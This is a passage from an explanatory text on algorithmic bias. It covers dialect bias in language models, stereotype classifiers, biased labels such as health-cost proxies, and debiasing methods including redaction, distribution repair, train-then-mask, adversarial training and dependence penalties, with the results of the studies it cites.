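Testing a model on one text at a time can also understate the problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found larger differences in three older or smaller models when the models rated both dialect versions of a tweet together, as they might when ranking applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Training one model to give both versions the same scores reduced the differences for some traits but increased them for others.

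The training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major data sets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during human-feedback training, tend to give standard English higher scores.

### Classifiers that look for stereotypes

A stereotype classifier flags text that expresses a stereotype so that someone can review it before publishing it or using it as training data. It would not flag the Singapore résumés, because listing Malay as a language is not a generalization about Malay people.

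*Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) defines a stereotype by four parts: a group, a relation, an attribute and the society that holds the belief. "Asians are good at math" is a stereotype in the United States. "Football players are weak" is just as sweeping, but is an anti-stereotype because it contradicts what people expect. Telling them apart therefore requires knowledge of a society's beliefs. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters often failed to distinguish the two.

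Classifiers learn this from labelled examples. For *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025) compiled 5,012 sentences from two existing collections. Three annotators separately judged whether each sentence contained a stereotype and whether it was biased, meaning unfairly for or against someone, and the majority decided each label. The annotators' agreement was 0.77 for stereotypes and 0.62 for bias, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

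The researchers then took language models already trained on large amounts of text and added a final layer to each. This layer turns a sentence's representation, the list of numbers the model uses to encode it, into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the annotators' labels. The researchers used 72% of the sentences for training, 8% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The best F1 was about 0.90 for stereotypes and 0.77 for bias. Training a model on both tasks at once usually helped it detect bias, but had mixed effects on detecting stereotypes.

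A large language model can do the task with only instructions and a few examples. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (Gunturi, Mun and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find racial stereotypes in Reddit posts. The model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of 50 posts, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. But 50 posts is a small sample, and the researchers had picked Sonnet because it matched the human labels better than other models.

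### Where stereotype classifiers fail

"They are lazy" and "They always seem to avoid work" express the same stereotype, but the second is harder to detect. Gunturi and colleagues wrote five explicit and five implicit versions of each of 66 stereotypes, then used a program to select posts that resembled them and passed those posts to Claude. A strict similarity threshold excluded the subtler stereotypes, while a loose one let in too many irrelevant posts.

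Classifiers also flag sentences that mention a stereotype without endorsing it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a detector that flagged 36,681 of 555,767 sentences about gender, age or religion. One of them scored 0.72, above the cut-off of 0.626, although it refers explicitly to "the italian female stereotype of a mother cooking pasta". Gunturi and colleagues similarly warn that moderation systems may flag people who describe their own experiences to challenge a stereotype.

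Some apparent errors reflect disagreement between people. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examines detectors of sexism in Arabic comments. Where the three annotators had split two to one, the models' labels differed from the majority label 30–45% of the time, but a randomly chosen annotator's label would also differ from it a third of the time. Disagreement between annotators doesn't explain every error. One type of model flagged neutral debate about gender roles that all three had considered acceptable, even though its instructions included the annotators' definition of sexism.

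All three of Tomar and colleagues' annotators were Indian, while most of the stereotypes came from a Western context, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the labels. Shejole and Bhattacharyya write that a classifier can't reliably judge statements about a group missing from its training data. They recommend that it first identify the group and decline to answer if the training data has no examples of that group.

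Test scores can also make a classifier look more useful than it will be on ordinary text, where stereotypes are rarer. Suppose 2% of 100,000 sentences contain a stereotype, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 1,800 sentences that contain stereotypes and 4,900 that don't, so only about 27% of its warnings will be right. This is a good reason to let a person decide what to do with each flagged sentence. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a tool that gives each sentence a label and a confidence score but corrects nothing automatically.

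Job advertisements need a different kind of check, because an advertisement can put off women or men without mentioning either. The simplest tools count words from a list associated with men, such as "competitive" and "dominant", and a list associated with women, such as "supportive" and "nurturing". An employer can then replace some of the words or balance them. The lists are easy to understand but ignore context, so "competitive salary" may count as masculine wording. They also can't show whether the wording changed who applied, which requires data on applicants.

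### When the label is biased

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between what someone wants to predict and what the label records, where the mismatch differs between groups. The label may measure the wrong thing, such as spending instead of illness, or it may measure the right thing less accurately for one group, as when doctors miss more cases of a disease among patients who rarely visit them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for such problems.

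The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

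Suppose two patients are equally ill, but their care costs $10,000 a year for the white patient and $7,000 for the Black patient. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly gives the Black patient a lower score. If the cut-off for extra help is $9,000, only the white patient gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

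Checking the predictions against actual costs would not reveal this problem, because the predictions could be accurate. The researchers instead took Black and white patients with the same score and compared them on a better measure of need, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, these patients would have been about equally sick.

An auditor can also replace the suspect label with a better one, retrain the model and see who it selects. In the first section's example, managers rated 70% of men and 50% of women as good employees. The employer could ask new reviewers to rate a sample of the same people's work without knowing who did it. If they rated 60% of each group as good, this would be strong evidence that the original ratings were biased, and the employer could train the model on the new ones. Sales figures would be cheaper to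 collect, but they would be biased too if managers had given men the better customers.

### Why tests on the inputs miss a biased label

A test of proxy capacity compares the inputs with race and doesn't use the label, so it gives the same result whether the algorithm predicts costs or illness. A test of proxy use might show that the model relies on past spending, but it would not show that future spending is the wrong thing to predict.

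Giving the model each patient's race doesn't solve the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of having diabetes, as shown by either a diagnosis or a blood test, for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health characteristics, so doctors have fewer chances to diagnose them.

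*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the argument that an algorithm with a biased target will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". The problem does start with the target, but the choice of inputs can still make a difference. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to the health-spending case and compares two models that predict future costs, one using patients' demographics, current health and past spending, and the other using only current health. The paper concludes that leaving out inputs can make such a model both more accurate about medical need and more equitable. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects unequal access to care, so a model without it is less likely to reproduce that inequality.

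This fits the earlier experiment with census data in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, where biased labels did the most harm when the inputs revealed people's sex. A proxy test can therefore show that a model could reproduce a bias in the label. But an auditor needs another measure of the outcome to find out whether the label is biased, and often nobody has collected one.

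## Changing or removing features before training

Changing the values of a feature that a test has flagged usually preserves more of its useful information than deleting it, but the result is harder to check.

### Deleting columns

Lenders often remove one feature at a time, retrain the model, and see whether the disparity between groups shrinks without much loss of accuracy. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed named this "drop-one" analysis as their main way of reducing bias.

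Many interviewees thought drop-one analysis no longer worked for complex models. One reason is that when a column is deleted, a model can shift its weight to others that carry the same information. Each of these columns would then appear not to matter, so the method works poorly against a proxy like the 58-column one in the crime data.

Deleting many columns at once does more to weaken such a proxy but also removes more of the information that the model needs. According to Black and colleagues, some modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC is meaningful, and several lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it.

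Some firms also make it hard for model builders to choose the right column to change or remove. To keep race and sex out of their models, these firms hide demographic data and bias test results from the builders, who learn that they must change the model but not what to change. A few firms search more thoroughly by training thousands of candidate models with different designs and picking the least discriminatory one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best.

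### Redacting words

Redaction is the equivalent of deletion for text. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a hiring system that strips names, locations and phone numbers from résumés, then sorts the remaining text into sections such as skills and education for a model to score. That text can still include languages and hobbies, from which the models tested by Tan and colleagues inferred ethnicity and sex. Video interviews are even harder to redact because voice and appearance can reveal gender, as Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023).

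An engineer can go further and redact ordinary words that correlate with sex. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, using 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology training programme. They first replaced names with placeholders and changed every explicitly male word to its female equivalent, such as "he" to "she" and "fraternity" to "sorority", because neutral words would have made some sentences ungrammatical.

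Before the change to female words, a small language model called DistilBERT identified the applicant's sex 99.9% of the time. Afterwards its accuracy was 63%, which is lower than the 69% it would have scored by guessing "man" every time, because 69% of the letters were about men. A fairer measure is the average of the model's success rates for women and for men, on which any kind of guessing would score 50%. DistilBERT scored 57%, so the letters still contained a little information about sex.

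The researchers then found the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives that most strongly suggested each sex to the model, masked them all, and retrained it. DistilBERT's average fell only from 57% to 56%, and RoBERTa's rose from 55% to 57%. With about 900 letters in the test set, chance could explain changes this small. Llama 2's average dropped to exactly 50%, but its other scores show that it was labelling every letter "male". This may be a failure of training, since the two smaller models still found a signal.

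The redaction also damaged the letters. One version masked words such as "research", "leadership" and "anesthesia", which presumably matter to an anaesthesiology training programme. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that masking leaves broken sentences and can hide applicants' strengths and experiences. They suggest that software could instead alert reviewers to the amount of gendered language in a letter.

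Redaction worked better in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025), which used 24,000 synthetic applicants, each with a short biography, a fair score and a second score biased against women. A model trained on the biased scores never received the applicants' sex, but it inferred it well enough from the biographies that women made up only 30.6% of its top 500. The researchers found the words that most influenced the scores and masked those that pointed to sex, such as "husband". When they retrained the model on the same biased scores, women's share rose to 49.2%.

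The shortlist also became more accurate, with 75.4% of the applicants with the best fair scores included, up from 71.2%. A model trained on fair scores from the start shortlisted 78.2%. So when the labels are biased, some of the accuracy that an organisation loses through redaction is only accuracy at reproducing the bias. But this database was an easy test for redaction, because its fair scores came from a formula based on qualifications and employment sector, and the biographies contained little other relevant information for redaction to remove.

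### Giving each group the same distribution

Blurring a column is less drastic than deleting it. In 2017, Science News' *Machines are getting schooled on fairness* described replacing more and more digits of people's ZIP codes with fake values until the codes no longer predict race. This also blurs other information in the codes, including some that the decision may legitimately need.

Distribution repair is more selective. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed changing a column so that every group has the same spread of values, while keeping the order of people within each group. It takes a numeric column and a record of each person's group, and works as follows:

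1. Rank people within their own group.
2. For each rank, find the value that each group has at that rank, and take the median. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give everyone at that rank the median value.

In symbols, a person in group x with value y gets the new value A(Fₓ(y)), where Fₓ(y) is the person's rank within the group, from 0 to 1, and A(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u. Here is the repair for career gaps, in months, of four women and four men:

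| Rank within group | Woman's gap | Man's gap | Repaired gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Longest | 24 | 8 | 16 |

Each repaired value belongs to one woman and one man, so sex can't be inferred from the column alone. If an employer rejected everyone with a gap of more than ten months, the rule would exclude two women and no men using the original values, but one woman and one man using the repaired values.

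Some individuals have grounds to complain. The man with an eight-month gap fails, while the woman with a twelve-month gap passes. One of the two men with no gap gets a repaired gap of three months because the example breaks their tie arbitrarily. The method removes the whole difference between the groups, so if long gaps did affect performance, it would discard some relevant information.

Partial repair is a compromise. The engineer chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 and moves each value that fraction of the way to its repaired value:

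new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

At λ = 0.5, the woman's 24 months become 20 and the man's 8 become 12. The column still reveals something about sex, but less than before.

The method needs each person's group both in training and when the decision is made. To convert a new applicant's gap, an employer must know whether to rank it among the women's or the men's, and using sex in this way raises legal questions. Feldman and colleagues note that the ranking can use a different grouping. Texas, for example, ranks students within high schools instead of racial groups and admits the top tenth of each class to the University of Texas. This avoids recording race but helps only to the extent that schools differ in racial makeup.

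Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on Adult, the census data from earlier sections, and on the credit records of 1,000 people in Germany, with age as the protected attribute. Models trained on the original data failed the four-fifths test, but repair could bring both data sets up to the threshold. The researchers measured performance as the average of the model's success rates for the two outcomes. Full repair reduced it from about 74% to 72% on Adult, and from about 72% to 50% on the German data, which is no better than guessing. Repairing Adult for sex and race together reduced performance about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs.

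The repair works only on values with a natural order, so the researchers first deleted unordered categories. The good result for Adult therefore does not cover relationship status, the column that best reveals sex. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes another method, which uses a chain of models to adjust any number of columns, including categorical ones.

More seriously, Feldman and colleagues' method repairs each column separately, so it can miss complex proxies. In the coin-toss example from the first section, each column already has the same distribution for women and men, so the repair would not change either one. Together, the two columns would still reveal everyone's sex.

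For organisations that already have a model, *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) proposes randomly altering the inputs of people in the disadvantaged group, but only in ways that improve their outcomes. This also requires knowing who belongs to the group. The paper acknowledges another drawback, which is that because the alterations are random, a rejected loan applicant might succeed by applying again.

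### Learning a correction from the other features

Sharma proposes a feature adjuster that needs people's group membership only during training. It adds a correction to the feature that the distributional proxy test flagged and leaves the others unchanged. A separate model calculates each person's correction from the unflagged features.

Suppose most people with long career gaps are women, and women are also more likely to have worked part-time. The adjuster might learn to subtract four months from the gap of anyone who has worked part-time. Some women with long gaps would then fall in the same range as men with shorter ones, so women would make up a smaller share of the people with the longest gaps. Men who have worked part-time get the same reduction, so the employer doesn't need to know anyone's sex to use the adjuster.

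Training looks for the correction that minimises

L(g) = D(x + g(o), Z) + λ‖g(o)‖

where x is the flagged feature, o is the person's other features, g(o) is the correction and Z is group membership. D is the statistic from the proxy test, the group's highest share in any region of the adjusted feature. The second term penalises large corrections, and a smaller λ allows larger ones. With no penalty, the adjuster could scramble the feature until it was worthless.

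The learning algorithm must calculate how a small change in the correction would affect D, but the shares change abruptly when a person moves from one region to the next. Sharma therefore spreads each person across several nearby regions during training and replaces the highest share with a smooth approximation. The version used in the experiments squares this approximation and penalises the average squared correction.

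Sharma first tried the adjuster on synthetic data, where it reduced the highest group share by 35–72%. Every feature that had failed the proxy test then passed. When the flagged feature was a strong predictor of the label, the adjusted version kept 68–90% of the AUC that the original had added. For weak predictors the figure ranged from 39% to 137%, but these percentages are not very meaningful because the original had added so little AUC.

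The more realistic experiment used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The proxy test flagged education because people without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to be of "some other race", a census category that covered 11.7% of the data. Education barely exceeded the threshold, with a share of 0.29 against 0.28. Deleting it reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table compares deletion with a neural-network adjuster and with random noise. Its last column shows the percentage of education's contribution to AUC that remains after each method.

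| Version of education | Highest group share | Contribution kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 51% |
| Moderate noise | 0.256 | 11% |
| Heavy noise | 0.149 | none |
| Deleted | 0.114 | none |

At λ = 1 the adjuster barely changed the feature. At the three stronger settings, it kept far more of education's predictive value than adding noise did, for a similar reduction in the group's share. The amounts are small because education added only about 0.01 to AUC, but they would matter to a lender concerned with very small differences in accuracy.

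### Whether the adjuster removes the proxy or hides it

The correction is calculated from features that the decision model also receives, so the model may be able to reverse it. In the example, a model whose inputs include part-time work can add the four months back. More generally, if the adjusted feature is x + g(o), subtracting g(o) recovers x exactly. The adjusted data therefore contain all the information in the original data, so a flexible enough classifier could predict the protected attribute equally well from either.

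So the adjuster cannot remove a complex proxy that involves the whole data set. It also can't make the data as a whole more revealing, but it can create a new complex proxy from a few columns, such as the adjusted gap and part-time work. Together, these columns then reveal what the flagged feature used to reveal by itself.

Whether a decision model reverses the correction depends on the algorithm and on how much that improves its predictions. A simple linear model may be unable to reproduce a complicated correction, while a large collection of decision trees could come close. The adjuster may have outperformed noise partly because a model can learn to undo a correction that depends on its other inputs but can't undo random noise.

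The adjuster also works only if the other features contain information about the protected attribute. Sharma's synthetic data deliberately included two columns that together revealed group membership, although neither failed the proxy test. Without such columns, the adjuster could not determine whose values to change, and its corrections would act much like noise.

Like the proxy test, the adjuster deals only with simple proxies, as Sharma acknowledges. It could help a lender that reviews features one at a time, but using it is much weaker evidence that the lender's model no longer distinguishes between groups. To check this, an auditor would have to train a classifier on all the adjusted features together and compare the decision model's outcomes for each group.

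### Rewriting text in neutral wording

Sharma suggests extending the idea to language models, with a classifier that flags revealing text and a second system that rewrites it. Rewriting can be more precise than redaction. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online post about cooking ahead for "busy uni days", which reveals that the writer has been to university. One model changed the phrase to "busy weekdays" and changed almost nothing else. Another changed it to "hectic academic days", which still reveals the writer's education, and reworded much of the rest of the post.

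Researchers tested several rewriting methods on synthetic posts containing clues to attributes such as age, gender and location. For each method, they measured how often another model failed to infer the attribute and how many words the rewrite shared with the original. When GPT-5 followed instructions written by experts, the attribute stayed hidden 18% of the time, with a word-overlap score of 88 out of 100. When one model repeatedly guessed the attribute and GPT-5 revised the text after each guess, the attribute stayed hidden 64% of the time, but the overlap score was 58. A method that added enough randomness to hide the attribute 95% of the time had an overlap score of 1.5.

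Loiseau and colleagues' own method searches automatically for better instructions. For one smaller model, it raised the share of hidden attributes from 13% to 23% and slightly increased the overlap, but most attributes remained exposed.

Rewording can also lose facts that a decision depends on. In another test, the same model rewrote descriptions of medical cases to disguise the writing style, and the researchers checked whether a reader model could still choose the correct diagnosis. The reader model was right 59% of the time when the rewriter had basic instructions. The optimised instructions disguised the style much better, but accuracy fell to 46%, even though those instructions required the rewriter to preserve every fact essential to the diagnosis. A résumé rewriter could lose evidence of an applicant's skills in the same way.

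Similarity scores are a poor way to detect this kind of loss. *Tau-Eval* (2025) compared them with how useful anonymised texts remained for particular tasks, and found them unreliable for all but one task, which involved short medical texts. The damage varied widely between tasks, and no rewriting method was best for all of them.

A high similarity score doesn't show that the text is neutral, either. *GeNRe* (2025), which describes a system that uses collective nouns to make French text gender-neutral, warns that measures of similarity in meaning can overlook differences in grammatical form. A sentence that keeps its masculine endings may score well because its meaning has hardly changed.

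Language models often fail to make text gender-neutral in languages that mark gender in their grammar. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), models produced fully neutral text in only 40% of cases on two sets of Italian sentences, and left 38% fully gendered. The larger models sometimes succeeded, but often by repeating one device, such as adding the word "persona" ("person").

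Rewriting could also hide dialect, which would address the bias against African American English described in the previous section. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate tweets in the dialect into standard English. The translations scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity, and three native speakers of the dialect checked their quality, though some changes in meaning may remain, according to the paper. The native speakers' judgement is better evidence than the similarity score, because changing "he be working" to "he is working" alters only one word but loses the habitual meaning. For résumés, a more useful test would be whether recruiters credit the applicant with the same skills and experience in the original and rewritten versions.

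## Training methods that stop a model from relying on proxies

Engineers can also leave the data as it is and change how the model learns from it. One of the simplest ways is to give the model the protected attribute during training, then hide it when the model makes decisions.

### Train then mask

Take the 1,000 employees from the career-gap example, but suppose that managers gave them numerical scores. A gap really lowers someone's score by 0.1, and prejudice lowers every woman's score by 0.5. Women make up 80% of the people with a gap and 40% of those without one. A linear regression that leaves out sex will therefore give the gap a coefficient of

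−0.1 + (−0.5)(0.8 − 0.4) = −0.3

Two-thirds of this penalty comes from prejudice against women, which the regression has attributed to the gap. If the regression includes sex, the coefficient for the gap returns to −0.1, and the coefficient for being a woman is −0.5. Scoring applicants by their actual sex would reproduce the prejudice, so the employer enters the same sex for everyone, which shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

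*Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (2023) credits Pope and Sydnor (2011) and Yang and Dobbie (2020) with proposing ways to remove proxy effects from linear regressions. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) extended the idea to other classifiers and called it "train then mask". The method trains the model on all the data, sets the protected attribute to one value for everyone, and then chooses the cut-off that gives the best accuracy on a separate set of records.

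The smaller coefficient can change the ranking when applicants also differ in other qualifications. Suppose a qualification adds 0.2 to the score and is equally common among women and men, with and without gaps. If the model is trained without sex, a woman with a gap and the qualification scores 0.1 less than a woman with neither. With train then mask, she scores 0.1 more. Ghili and colleagues treat this kind of reversal as a symptom of proxy use, because both applicants are women and their sex can't justify ranking them differently from the model trained on all the data. If the gap were the only feature, however, masking would leave the ranking unchanged, and an employer who rejected the lowest scorers would still reject the same people.

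Ghili and colleagues prefer this test to comparing selection rates because a group can face discrimination and still do better overall. In their example, a college admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four other applicants, but it rejects one member of the protected group while admitting an applicant from outside it with the same test score and activities. Equalising the admission rates would make things worse for the protected group, which already faces discrimination.

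### What masking assumes

The proof that train then mask works requires the model to be separable, which roughly means that how it ranks two people of the same sex doesn't depend on which sex that is. Suppose managers ignore men's gaps but take 0.2 off women's scores for them, so the model isn't separable. A gap then lowers an applicant's score by 0.2 if the employer enters "woman" for everyone and by nothing if it enters "man". *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* describes a compromise in which each person is scored as a member of each group and given a weighted average of those scores. With equal weights, a gap would lower anyone's score by 0.1. People with the same features still get the same score, but the size of the penalty depends on the weights.

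Masking also assumes that the prejudice is against women as such. If managers disliked career gaps for no good reason, part of the −0.1 would be prejudice too, and adding sex to the regression wouldn't remove it. It also wouldn't correct an unfair input, such as a bad reference from a prejudiced manager.

The model also needs enough data to distinguish the protected attribute from its proxies. In the Adult census data, nearly everyone listed as "Husband" is a man. A linear model can separate the effect of being a husband from that of being a man only by assuming that sex makes the same difference for married and unmarried people. Ridge regression splits weight between correlated columns, so it can assign some of the effect of sex to its proxies even when sex is in the model.

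Ghili and colleagues tested the method on Adult, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. A linear classifier trained with sex labelled 24.8% of men and 7.8% of women as high earners, a difference of 17.0 percentage points. Deleting sex reduced the difference only to 16.3 points, presumably because the classifier relied on columns such as relationship status instead. Train then mask reduced it to 9.2 points, while accuracy fell from 82.5% to 82.3%. The method also helped with a neural network, to which the proof doesn't apply, reducing the difference from 17.3 to 10.1 points. Its advantage over deletion was smaller on the Compas criminal justice records, where the difference between groups was 22 points with deletion and 20 with masking.

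### Adversarial training

Masking suits models that combine a few separate columns. A neural network that reads text can pick up sex from countless combinations of words, and entering the same sex for everyone doesn't remove those words. Adversarial training tries to stop the network from encoding the protected attribute at all. The system has three parts: an encoder, which turns each text into a representation, a predictor for the main task, and an adversary that guesses the protected attribute. Training repeats these steps:

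1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into representations.
2. The predictor uses the representations to predict the labels, and the adversary uses them to guess the protected attribute.
3. The algorithm adjusts the adversary to make its guesses better.
4. It adjusts the encoder and predictor to make the predictions better, and also adjusts the encoder to make the adversary's guesses worse.

The encoder's objective is to minimise

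L = L(task) − λ L(adversary)

where each L on the right measures how wrong that part's outputs are. The number λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up to hide the attribute. Suppose that one representation gives a task loss of 0.40 and an adversary loss of 0.45. Another hides sex completely, which raises the adversary's loss to 0.69, the value for a coin toss, but it also raises the task loss to 0.45. At λ = 1, the totals are −0.05 and −0.24, so training favours the second representation. At λ = 0.1, they are 0.355 and 0.381, so it favours the first.

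Engineers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The reversal layer passes representations to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradients returning to the encoder by −λ. The same calculation therefore updates the adversary to reduce its loss and the encoder to increase that loss.

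### An adversary that sees only the prediction

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its internal representation. If the adversary can't guess sex from the prediction better than chance, women and men receive each prediction at the same rate. If engineers also give the adversary the true label, the model has to achieve equalised odds, which means that women and men with the same true label have the same error rates.

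On Adult, the second version reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and changed the error rates as follows:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners labelled high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners labelled low | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The rates for women and men are now close, mainly because the model got worse at recognising men with high incomes and hardly got better at recognising such women.

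This kind of adversary checks the effect on outcomes, so a model can satisfy it and still use proxies if something else cancels out their effect. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, the model received a protected attribute and a second feature that correlated with it. Ordinary training gave each a weight of about 0.7. Training with the adversary gave the second feature a weight of 0.6 and the protected attribute a weight of −0.6, which cancelled out the information that the second feature carried about the protected attribute. In the career-gap example, the equivalent would be adding 0.03 to every woman's score to make up for women's more frequent gaps. This would explicitly use sex in the decision, which may be unlawful.

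The method is also sensitive to its training settings. Zhang and colleagues had to increase the adversary's influence gradually while reducing the training step size, and they warn that poor settings can quickly make training fail.

### A fresh classifier can find what the adversary missed

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a protected attribute is gone when an adversary does no better than chance. They trained encoders on tweets for two tasks: predicting whether a tweet had come with positive or negative emojis, and whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were gender, age, and race; an earlier project had estimated race from users' words and locations. Each group made up half of the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

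In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy at guessing race was down to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations. This classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it identified race 56.0% of the time. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the figure was 59.7%. The fresh classifier also beat chance in every other combination they tried:

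| Main task | Protected attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information about race but very little about gender and age. It also reduced accuracy on the emoji task from 67.4% to 64.7%.

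One likely reason is that the adversary must adapt to an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the new classifier trains on a finished one. Rare words may also contribute. Tweets that new classifiers consistently identified contained less common words than tweets on which the classifiers disagreed, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too rarely for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

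Hiring data would usually be harder to clean than these balanced tweets, because past decisions often correlate with sex or race. Elazar and Goldberg simulated this by making the emoji labels correlate with race. A newly trained classifier then identified race 73.5% of the time without adversarial training and 60.6% with it.

They also tried to strengthen the adversary. A larger adversary or a higher λ helped with some attributes but not with race in the emoji task, and a λ of 5 stopped the encoder from learning that task. Using five adversaries at once cut the fresh classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could no longer learn the main task. Since no setting removed the information completely, they advise engineers always to check with a separately trained classifier instead of trusting the adversary's own score.

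Later researchers looked for better objectives, and some turned to editing the representations of trained models. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that adversarial methods still often leave information about the protected attribute behind and can be unstable. Newer methods hide more of this information, but most offer little guarantee that a sufficiently flexible classifier couldn't recover the attribute.

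### Penalties on statistical dependence

An engineer can avoid the contest between encoder and adversary by calculating directly how much the representation depends on the protected attribute. The objective becomes

L = L(task) + λ × dependence(representation, protected attribute)

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a common measure of dependence that can detect nonlinear relationships that correlation misses. For data with only a few possible values, its simplest form compares the share of people who have each combination of values with the share expected if the two variables were independent. In the career-gap example, 20% of applicants are women with a gap. If gaps were unrelated to sex, the figure would be 12.5%. All four combinations of sex and gap differ from their expected shares by 7.5 percentage points, so HSIC, the sum of the squared differences, is 4 × 0.075²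 = 0.0225.

HSIC can also detect complex proxies if it is calculated on the whole representation. In the coin-toss example from the first section, HSIC is zero for each column separately but 0.125 for the two together. For the long lists of numbers inside a neural network, HSIC is calculated from the similarity between people's representations instead of by counting combinations. It is above zero if people from the same group tend to have more similar representations than people from different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity and data on the whole population, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

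Simai and colleagues use this penalty in a system that doesn't need labels for the main task. An encoder produces a cleaned version of a language model's representation, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the cleaned version and the protected attribute. Because the decoder already receives the attribute, keeping it in the cleaned version doesn't help reduce the rebuilding error. The loss is the rebuilding error plus λ × HSIC.

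Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and HSIC is zero, the cleaned representation keeps everything except the protected attribute. The proof assumes that this remaining information is independent of the attribute, which is seldom true in hiring. If women have more career gaps, a representation that preserves everyone's gap also reveals something about their sex. The researchers acknowledge this conflict, and in their simulations small departures from independence did only slight damage. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training on a limited data set will reach the ideal solution, so they check the results with separately trained classifiers.

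They compared their system with earlier erasure methods on a set of biographies, where the task was to predict people's professions while hiding their gender. It gave a better trade-off than all of them, including a version of Obliviator, the previous best method, that had access to the profession labels. It was also easier to train. The trade-off covers only accuracy and how well a classifier can recover gender. An employer would also need to know whether women and men with the same experience receive the same predictions.

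### Removing a group's influence from the other features

Burke's *Overcoming Bias in AI Technologies* describes a method by Hajime Shimao, Warut Khern-am-nuai, Karthik Kannan and Junpei Komiyama for "actively suppressing" the ways discrimination affects other variables. In the article's example, students from schools in poor areas, many of them Black, may have lower high-school grades, although these grades probably have little bearing on how they will perform after university. The method weakens the relationship between race and grades instead of lowering the standard for Black applicants.

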